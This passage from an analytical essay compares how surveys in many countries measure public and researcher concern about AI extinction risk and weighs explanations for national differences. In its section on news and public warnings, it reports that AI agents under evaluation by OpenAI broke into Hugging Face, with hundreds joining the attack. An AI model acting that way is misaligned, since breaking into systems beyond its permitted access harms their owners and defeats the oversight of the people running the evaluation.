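The same gap between support for precautions and expectation of disaster appears for other threats. In a 2022 YouGov poll, 72% of Britons said the government should prepare for bees dying out, but only 16% thought this was one of the most likely causes of human extinction. Agreement that AI risk deserves priority therefore means little unless we know how many people would say the same about other threats.

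Asking people to choose from a list also lowers the share who call a technology likely. When Dupont's respondents were asked to tick every technology they thought likely within 30 years, 43% ticked a computer program as intelligent as a human. When a second poll asked directly about that technology, 72% called it likely. Dupont attributes the gap to people picking a few examples from a list instead of ticking everything they agree with.

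An open question produces a lower figure still for AI, which only 9% named in the Rethink Priorities survey, although some other threats scored higher there than on YouGov's list. Climate change scored 58% on the open question against 38% on the list, and pandemics 37% against 29%, probably because most people in the open survey named three threats while YouGov's respondents selected about two. If AI's figure had increased in the same proportion as either of these, between 22% and 26% would have named it. Nuclear war also scored lower on the open question (42%, including other weapons of mass destruction, against 55% on the list), but probably because many people wrote only "war"; 75% mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction.

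Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons for the low figure for AI. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, or they may think of it and worry about looking silly. The comparison isn't exact, because the surveys were more than a year apart and only the open question set a limit of 100 years.

The British figure of 9% is probably out of date. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, has asked samples of about 300 Americans a similar open question since December 2022. The share naming AI rose from about 7% in an early round to 24% in the latest. The margins of error are about three and five points respectively, so chance doesn't explain the rise.

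It is harder to say how much British opinion has changed since 2023. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, no more than 16% in any of the nine countries picked AI from the list, so by that measure British concern had not grown in two years. In Politico's poll thirteen months later, close to two-thirds of Britons saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Part of that jump must come from the form of the question, since people could choose "moderate" without ranking AI above nuclear war. Part may also come from timing, because Politico's fieldwork began on 13 September, just after what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls an online panic, in which an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views.

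### What researchers worry about and what they think possible

AI researchers also rarely name existential threats when asked an open question about their worries. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses from people working in 92 countries. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered it, 3.4% named an existential threat, such as a rogue AI taking over. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%).

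The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped them. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, advanced AI in 2.0% and human disempowerment in 1.0%. Since an answer could fall into several categories, between 4% and about 10% of researchers gave an answer related to catastrophic risk.

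Surveys that ask for a probability give a very different impression. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI researchers' median estimate was 5% on one of several versions of the extinction question in a 2023 survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports, citing the same series of surveys, that roughly 40% of researchers gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

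Both results can be true of the same person. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry most about fraud, which is happening now, and a question that allows one answer will record only the fraud. O'Donovan and colleagues object that probability questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain they are. That criticism of the numbers is fair, but the open question hides every worry except the first. The samples also differ. Only 7.6% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted responded to their survey, which was only in English.

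Among O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Similarly, older Americans in 2023 doubted both that AI would outsmart people and that it would cause extinction.

Question wording also affects probability estimates. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median about 15%. People asked for a percentage tend to answer between 1 and 99, even when they think an event is almost impossible. In work by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, people's estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the question asked for odds and gave examples of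 rare events such as an asteroid strike. A fall of that size would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. Because the format and the examples changed together, it isn't clear which caused the drop.

### Experiments with headlines

When polls with different wording find different levels of concern, the people surveyed may also have differed. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of the question.

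In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read nothing if they were in the control group. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

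The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings. A dash means that the study has no comparable measure.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000 people, UK and US) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
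| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The significance labels are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the 0.42 fall in Study 2 suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Five alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That effect is modest compared with the differences between question forms in Britain, although the scales aren't directly comparable.

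Hoes and Gilardi's capability question asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. After the first study, they realised that people might be answering about likelihood, impact or both. When they asked about the two separately, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. So a pollster who asks how bad an AI catastrophe would be will find about as much concern as there is about bias or misinformation, and one who asks how likely it is will find less.

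A factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, put questions about existential risks and questions about immediate risks into separate groups. This gives some support to the separate-attitudes account, but because both groups are about dangers, it doesn't show how either relates to how much people like the AI they already use.

### Experiments with descriptions and messages

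The theories about independent selves and animism suggest that thinking of AI as having a mind makes people fear it more or less. If so, describing AI in human terms might change their answers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages about chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems. Half the texts used phrases such as "how they think", and the other half described the same facts in mechanical terms. Participants answered questions before and after reading. The 815 people who passed the comprehension test include a separate group described below.

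Human-like wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues analysed the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no effect on worry about losing control, on views of AI's effect on society and on nearly everything else they measured. The participants were English-speaking Americans who read the wording once, so the result may not apply to people who have heard machines described as companions since childhood.

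A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's overall effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, and the evidence for both changes was very strong. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, possibly because the questions about it were different before and after the reading, which adds noise. The test also had no comparison group, so some participants may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers expected.

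The fall in people's overall view of AI matters for the one-attitude account because it suggests that reading about catastrophe can make people dislike AI in general. The usual assumption is that disliking AI makes people readier to believe in catastrophe, and the influence may run in both directions.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages move people to act. They are advocates for AI regulation and argue that warnings about extinction are a poor way to get the public to demand it. They draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. While 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. These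 figures combine the five countries, so they can't show differences between them.

Trippenbach and colleagues divided that survey's respondents into 20 segments by their answers to 15 questions, and called one segment "Tech-Positive Urbanites". Its members used AI a great deal and were more willing than average to let it manage their money or mentor their children, yet they were also acutely worried about its risks. The separate-attitudes account predicts this combination. However, the researchers singled out this segment partly because its members felt that AI threatened their jobs, so their worry may not be about extinction.

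The message test covered only the United States. In October 2025, 1,063 adults judged 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four of the messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

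This result doesn't show that Americans disbelieved the extinction messages. A person can accept that AI might end humanity and still find a message about their child's safety a better reason to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the extinction messages' weak performance to people avoiding thoughts about death and having no personal experience of an AI takeover, but their test doesn't separate these explanations from disbelief.

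### Habits of agreeing

If wording can change British answers this much, differences of the same size between countries may have little to do with culture. Comparisons are especially likely to mislead when people in different countries have different habits when answering surveys, because using the same questionnaire everywhere doesn't remove the effect of those habits.

Suppose that a share *a* of people agree with any statement, and that a share *p* of everyone else agrees because they believe it. The pollster records

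*a* + (1 − *a*)*p*.

If *p* is 40% in two countries, but *a* is 5% in one and 30% in the other, agreement that AI threatens humanity will be 43% and 58%. The 15-point gap comes entirely from different rates of agreeing out of habit. If *a* stays the same but *p* is 50% in the first country and 32% in the second, agreement will be about 52% in both, which hides a real difference in concern.

Asking about the opposite statement exposes the problem. If half of each sample instead sees "AI will never threaten humanity", and everyone takes a side, agreement will be 62% in the first country and 72% in the second. Agreement with the two statements then adds up to 105% and 130%, and the excess over 100% is the share of people who would agree with either statement. Having people choose between messages, as Trippenbach and colleagues did, also avoids the problem, but shows only which message people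 prefer, not how many are worried.

### Middle options and "don't know"

Offering a middle answer can change survey results within one country. According to Dreksler and colleagues, the UK's Office for National Statistics found in 2023 that 14% of British adults thought AI had more benefits than risks, 28% thought the reverse and 43% thought the two were equal. In Deltapoll's survey that October, only 14% of British adults took neither side.

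Suppose that people in two countries hold the same opinions, and 75% of those who take a side agree that extinction risk from AI should be a priority. If 25% choose the middle option in one country and 47% in the other, agreement will be 56% and 40%, the percentages Deltapoll found in South Korea and Germany. A pollster could check whether the middle option explains the gap by removing it for a random half of each sample, or by asking everyone who chose it which way they lean.

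"Don't know" answers have a similar effect. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the views of the British public and AI researchers on whether companies should need explicit permission to train AI on people's work. 37% of the public and 47% of university researchers thought they should. But 25% of the public and 5% of the researchers in the survey said they didn't know. Leaving those people out gives about 49% in both groups, so the 10-point gap disappears.

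Leaving out "don't know" answers isn't always right, because the people who give them may lean one way. If everyone in the public sample had to choose, the share could be anywhere from 37% to 62%. For questions about extinction, the range may be widest in countries where few people have heard much about AI, which also have the least polling. Publishing the shares both with and without the "don't know" answers would show how much they change the result.

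### Translation

"Extinction" has no exact equivalent in some languages. German, for example, has *Aussterben*, used when a species dies out, and *Auslöschung*, which suggests that something wipes it out. The second sounds more violent and may produce a different answer. Translation can therefore make one public look more worried than another, or less worried than it is.

Pollsters can have a second translator put the question back into the original language, which catches mistakes but not differences in tone. It is better to randomly give people in the same country one of two versions. *Public opinion about existential risk* set out to compare "go extinct" with "be wiped out" in English this way, though for extinction in general, not specifically from AI. The same design would work with the two German words.

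Another check is to use the same word for "extinction" in questions about nuclear war and AI. If the Korean word is more alarming, South Koreans should report more concern about both. If they report more concern only about AI, the translation of "extinction" is an unlikely explanation.

The term used for AI may matter less, at least in the United States. According to Dreksler and colleagues, a 2018 study by Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans which applications used AI, robots, or AI and robots, and found little difference between the three. The study took place before chatbots made AI familiar, and other languages may distinguish AI from robots more sharply.

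### Telephone and online samples

If people keep quiet about their fears of AI to avoid looking silly, as Rethink Priorities suggests some may, they should do so more on the telephone, where an interviewer hears the answer, than online. Comparing a country polled by telephone with one polled online could then show a false difference in fear of extinction, or hide a real one if the country polled by telephone is more afraid.

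The two methods also reach different people. Of the public opinion studies of AI that Dreksler and colleagues examined, 91% were online, 43% recruited people online without any quotas or adjustments, and only 18% used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Weighting by age and education helps, but it can't make up for the absence of people who never go online, who are more common in poorer countries.

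The usual check is to run telephone and online surveys in the same country at the same time and measure the gap between their results. That gap may not apply in another country, because admitting to a fear of killer machines may be more embarrassing in some places than in others. A pollster comparing Japan with Italy would need telephone and online samples in both.

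## Why everyday comfort and catastrophic concern can part ways across countries

Better wording would remove some of the differences between countries, but probably not all. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between January and March 2026, and asked them to rate both AI's benefits and its dangers. On average, respondents in all nine countries expected benefits from AI and also agreed that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence.

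The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with a margin of error of about 0.1. The benefit score combines answers to four statements, on economic growth, government planning, political parties' contact with voters, and help against threats to humanity, so it is closer to a measure of general attitudes toward AI than of comfort with AI products.

| Respondents in | AI will bring benefits | Unchecked AI could pose existential threats | As AI makes more decisions, we risk losing control over our lives |
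|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.24 | 4.89 | 4.20 |
| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.33 | 5.11 |
| Spain | 4.69 | 5.40 | 5.19 |
| United States | 4.55 | 5.59 | 5.27 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 4.85 | 5.12 |
| United Kingdom | 4.37 | 5.60 | 5.34 |
| France | 4.25 | 5.65 | 5.31 |
| Germany | 4.25 | 5.03 | 5.05 |
| Finland | 4.11 | 5.54 | 4.74 |

Across countries, the rank correlation between benefits and existential threats is −0.42, or −0.26 without China, and neither figure is close to statistical significance. Germany's score on existential threats is probably too low, because Germans read that uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat, while people given the other versions read that it *could* be one.

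Five explanations for results like these do not depend on national values: belief in AI's power, news and public warnings, trust in the state, competing dangers, and low public attention to the issue. More than one may apply to the same country.

### Belief in AI's power

Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype expects little good or harm from it. If a person gives probability *p* to AI transforming society, and probability *q* to catastrophe given that transformation, their fear is *pq* and their hope is *p*(1 − *q*).

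Suppose *p* is 30% in one country and 80% in another, and *q* is 30% in both. Fear is then 9% in the first country and 24% in the second, while hope is 21% and 56%, so the second public is both more hopeful and more afraid. If *q* rises to 60% in the second country, fear rises to 48% and hope falls to 32%. Countries will rank in the same order on hope and fear if they differ mainly in *p*, but in opposite orders if they differ mainly in *q*.

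A Swedish survey described in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found groups that combined optimism and concern differently. Nearly half of respondents were mostly optimistic and only modestly concerned. The second-largest group expected medical advances but also mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence. The smallest group doubted that AI would transform society for better or worse. Across 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that people under 35 were the most likely to be excited about AI (56%) and also the most likely to be nervous about it (52%), so at least 8% of them were both.

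In Jungherr and colleagues' model, perceived benefits and the other variables together explained only about 15% of the variation in perceived risks, so the correlation between perceived risks and benefits can't be stronger than about 0.39 in either direction. If the two scales measured opposite ends of one attitude, the correlation would be about −0.82, given the scales' reliability. A habit of agreeing with every statement would hide some of a negative relation, but the habit would have to be strong to hide that much.

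This explanation is weak because it can fit any pair of answers. In the model above, *p* is hope plus fear, so some values of *p* and *q* will reproduce whatever people report. Belief in AI's power explains a national difference only if pollsters measure that belief separately, and where they have, the results are mixed. For example, most Thais and Indonesians expect AI to change their lives profoundly, but young Indonesians are far more worried about its dangers.

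Thais may expect AI to be a powerful tool rather than a system with its own goals. AI experts also disagree about this. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 41% of experts who were less familiar with "instrumental convergence" (the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off) thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 29% of experts who knew the concept.

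Belief in AI's power may explain why a public can be both hopeful and afraid. Researchers could test this by asking people in the same country how much they expect AI to change the world and how much they worry about catastrophe. If those who expect the most change are no more worried than those who expect very little, belief in AI's power would not explain the combination.

### News and public warnings

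Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so people depend on what journalists, scientists and politicians tell them about it, but they can judge a chatbot for themselves. News could therefore raise concern about catastrophe in a country without much effect on how people feel about the AI they use.

The public had heard a good deal about AI risk by the time Public First began interviewing people for Politico on 13 September 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see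 risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned about the risk were sincere, while 26% called the warnings marketing.

This news may have raised concern everywhere, but it doesn't seem to have created the differences between countries. Five of the six countries in the Politico poll were also in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, which ended in early March. France, the UK and the US scored higher than Spain and Germany on existential threats then, and Spain and Germany were again the least worried of the five in September. There would be a one-in-ten chance of this match if the surveys were unrelated, and the German wording made it more likely, but the differences probably predate the summer.

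News coverage of AI's harms may have differed between countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify 12,385 articles about these harms, published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Israel (21.4%) and the US (20.0%) had the largest shares of articles on safety, failures and limitations. If coverage determines catastrophic concern, Israelis should fear an AI catastrophe about as much as Americans do, even though they are much more optimistic about everyday AI.

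The comparison is rough, because the category combines ordinary malfunctions with AI that could kill everyone. The articles were also all in English and free to read, which is a serious limitation for India and Israel. Allaham and colleagues note that earlier studies of AI in the news rarely focused on risks. Comparing coverage of extinction risk in, say, South Korea, Germany and Indonesia would be much more useful.

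Political leaders may matter more than news outlets. In the same articles, right-leaning US outlets tended to cover AI safety by writing about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots' weak safeguards. Yet Republicans seem to have gone from slightly more worried than Democrats about extinction from AI in 2023 to less worried in 2026. President Trump dismissed warnings about existential risk between those years, and his supporters may have followed him. However, the 2023 and 2026 questions were different, and Trump may have been following his supporters.

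Finding more alarming coverage in more worried countries would not show that the coverage caused the worry, because journalists can also respond to their audiences' concerns. Pollsters could ask the same question before and after a major AI incident in countries that covered it differently. If concern rose just as much where the incident got little attention, news coverage would be a poor explanation of the national differences.

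### Trust that the state will keep AI under control

People who expect their government to control AI can use it without worrying much about where it will lead. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) argued that the Chinese public accepts AI more readily than Europeans do because it has more confidence in its government's competence. The *Edelman Trust Barometer* (2026) scored general trust in institutions at 77 in China and 76 in Indonesia, compared with an average of 56 across 28 countries.

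Chinese officials present AI as an opportunity while acknowledging its dangers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Xi Jinping has said that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". According to Lawfare, the heads of Chinese AI companies quietly concentrate on building tools. People in China may therefore hear about loss of control mainly from a government that promises to prevent it, whereas Americans hear about it from the people building the systems.

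The survey by Jungherr and colleagues partly tests whether trust in the state explains why Chinese respondents were less worried about AI than Taiwanese ones. Its statement on existential threats is about *unchecked* AI, so people can agree with it even if they trust the state to keep AI in check. Its statement about losing control over our lives has no such condition. China's average was 0.44 points below Taiwan's on the first statement and 0.91 below on the second. Trust in the state could explain why the gap was wider on the second, but not why Chinese respondents were less worried even about unchecked AI.

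In the US and Britain, low trust goes with high concern. According to Dreksler and colleagues, 68% of British adults in 2023 had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. A 2025 Pew survey reported by IT-Online found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, and Trump voters were later found to be less worried about extinction. But party loyalty could explain both results, since Republicans were in office and the president was dismissing the danger.

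Indonesia is the main problem for this explanation. Indonesians trust institutions almost as much as the Chinese do, and most trust their government to regulate AI, yet young Indonesians are far more likely than young Chinese to call AI's dangers very serious. An American survey, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also found that trust in the organisations managing AI did not predict support for developing it. That survey predates ChatGPT and asked about support rather than fear.

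Trust in government might reduce worry about everyday AI harms without reducing worry about catastrophic ones. An Indonesian could expect the government to deal with fake videos and unfair hiring software and still doubt that any government could control a machine more capable than its officials. A pollster could test whether trust reduces catastrophic concern by comparing Indonesians who trust the government most with those who trust it least. If both groups were equally afraid of losing control of AI, trust would not explain the level of catastrophic concern in Indonesia.

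### How far Chinese polls can be relied on

Chinese respondents may hide pessimistic views. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes censorship of both public and private life that now uses powerful AI systems. The New York Times' *China Punishes 'Excessively Pessimistic' Social Media Users* (2025) suggests that people can be punished simply for expressing pessimism. Respondents may not feel safe answering an online panel where their identities are known.

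This probably affects some questions more than others. The Chinese government warns about AI getting out of control, so agreeing with that warning isn't dissent. Chinese respondents agreed, on average, that uncontrolled AI could threaten human survival. Praise for the government is more suspect. Jungherr and colleagues asked people how much they trusted various countries to behave responsibly in the world, and Chinese respondents gave China 6.17 out of 7, while Americans gave the United States 4.64.

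Pollsters can reduce the fear of exposure with a list experiment. Half the sample sees four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus "I worry that AI will escape human control". Each person reports only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the fifth statement, although no individual has admitted it. Comparing this with answers to a direct question would show how much people were hiding their worry.

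Censorship can also shape what people honestly believe, which a list experiment can't detect. Chinese censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, so someone who says AI is safe may mean it but not have seen some of the evidence.

Even people who sincerely give favourable answers about AI may not be comfortable with it. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* traces Chinese enthusiasm for AI partly to the 1990s, when more than 24 million workers lost state-sector jobs and people learned that anyone who missed the next opportunity would get no help. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this fear of being left behind a "last bus" mentality. In 2023 more than 250,000 people in China paid for basic AI courses. A person who says that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may mean only that missing out on it is too risky. *China's Last Bus* says that most survey questions are too binary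 to distinguish this fear from excitement, and warns against a simple contrast between fearful Americans and optimistic Chinese.

If so, China's lead on everyday acceptance is smaller than it looks, and so is the gap there between comfort and concern. But fear of losing one's place in the job market is still very different from fear that AI will kill everyone.

### Competing dangers

People facing war, climate change or hunger may have little time to worry about advanced AI, but they can still enjoy a free translation app. If this explanation is right, people in poor or threatened countries should combine high acceptance of everyday AI with low concern about catastrophic risk.

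Much of the evidence suggests the opposite. In GlobeScan's survey, young people in poorer places were on average at least as worried about AI's dangers as those in rich ones. Jungherr and colleagues included Finland and Taiwan partly because both face security threats from a nearby power. The average score on existential threats from AI was 5.4 for these two and 5.3 for the other seven places.

In the United States, concern about other risks hasn't obviously reduced concern about AI either. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) reports particularly large increases in how serious Americans consider the risks of food shortages, financial crisis, democratic breakdown and civil war. Americans are still among the publics most worried about AI. Worries may accumulate, so that an anxious public finds everything more alarming.

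When a survey lets people choose only three threats, competing dangers can lower AI's position, but even then the effect may be small. The invasion of Ukraine led Britons to choose nuclear war more often, yet they chose other threats about as often as before. AI had little room to fall, but climate change and pandemics could have fallen further and stayed about level.

Someone who thinks competing dangers explain the national differences could argue that ratings are the wrong test, because being asked to rate AI makes people think about it when they otherwise would not. Public First's 15-country survey, described by GZERO Media, is a better test because people had to name their biggest worries. If Nigerians and South Africans named AI as often as Canadians and Germans did, competing dangers would explain little about the differences between countries.

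### Salience

People may believe in a danger but rarely think about it, even when nothing more urgent competes for their attention. The belief then has little influence on whether they like and use AI, so they can accept AI in everyday life and be concerned about catastrophic risk without much discomfort.

The best evidence is a poll of registered US voters that The Argument, a US magazine, ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% ranked AI as a top-two issue. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and ranked AI that highly.

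| | Share of voters | Put AI in their top two issues | As a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction likely | 27% | About 2% | About 7% |
| Did not think extinction likely | 73% | About 4% | About 5% |

The shares in the last column are approximate because the figures in the table are rounded. But believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made people barely more likely to rank it as a top issue.

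Discussing the results, Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. They noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the industries already most exposed to AI. They thought opinion could change quickly after a crisis. The poll predates the Hugging Face break-in, so AI may already have become a more important issue.

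Alternatively, many of the 27% may not have meant it. Survey respondents can say extinction is likely without any consequence, and a person who really expected it would presumably rank AI above petrol prices. If this is right, the poll reflects exaggerated concern rather than low salience. Pollsters could help test this by asking respondents what odds they give for extinction and whether they have talked about the subject with anyone in the past month.

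The poll also covers a country where most people are not comfortable with everyday AI, so it is weak evidence about publics that both like and fear AI. In those publics, the low-salience explanation predicts a stronger negative correlation between comfort and catastrophic concern among people who care a lot about AI. If the correlation were no stronger among people who ranked AI as a top issue, low salience would not explain why it is weak overall.

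### Which explanations fit which countries

The table compares the explanations with evidence from five countries. "Untested" means the surveys above have no relevant data for that country.

| | South Korea | Indonesia | China | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in AI's power | Fits | Fits | Explains the hope but not the low fear | Fits, if the answers are genuine | Explains the fear but not the low hope |
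| News and public warnings | Untested | Untested | Fits | Untested | Fits the party difference |
| Trust in the state | Untested | Doesn't fit | Fits in part | Untested | Fits |
| Competing dangers | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Untested | Untested | Doesn't fit |
| Salience | May fit | Untested | Untested | May fit | Fits |

South Koreans evidently think that AI is powerful, since they expect it to eliminate jobs. In 2023 they ranked first in support for making extinction risk from AI a priority, even though they live beside a nuclear-armed state. Young South Koreans are not especially alarmed, which could also be because they rarely think about extinction risk. People can support precautions against a danger they seldom think about.

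The first explanation predicts Indonesians' high hopes and high fear, although Indonesians may also choose strong answers more readily than most people. Japan could be the opposite case, where people expect little from AI and fear little from it. But Japanese respondents would also give weak answers to both kinds of question if they thought little about AI or were reluctant to choose strong answers. To distinguish these explanations, pollsters would need to ask them how powerful AI will become and compare their answers with those they give about other technologies.

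In China, the effects of trust in the state and controlled news are hard to separate, because the government that seeks people's trust also controls what they read. In the United States, low trust and public warnings both raise concern, but that concern has had little effect on voters' priorities because the issue is rarely on their minds.

None of the explanations fits Italy well. Italy was among the countries most concerned about AI in daily life in Pew's 2025 survey, but it had the lowest score on existential threats in the table at the start of this section. Doubts about AI's power don't easily explain the low score, because Italians expected almost as much benefit from AI as Americans did. Italy was among the countries more favourable to AI in 2023, and a fixed national character can't explain such a large change in two years.

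Germany is nearly as difficult to explain. Germans and the French expected equal benefits from AI, and both had heard the same warnings by September 2026, but the French were clearly more afraid of extinction. Germany is closer than France to the war in Ukraine, but so is Finland, where people worried more about AI. The German results count against all five explanations except trust in the state, and nobody has yet compared the fears of Germans who trust their government with those of Germans who don't.
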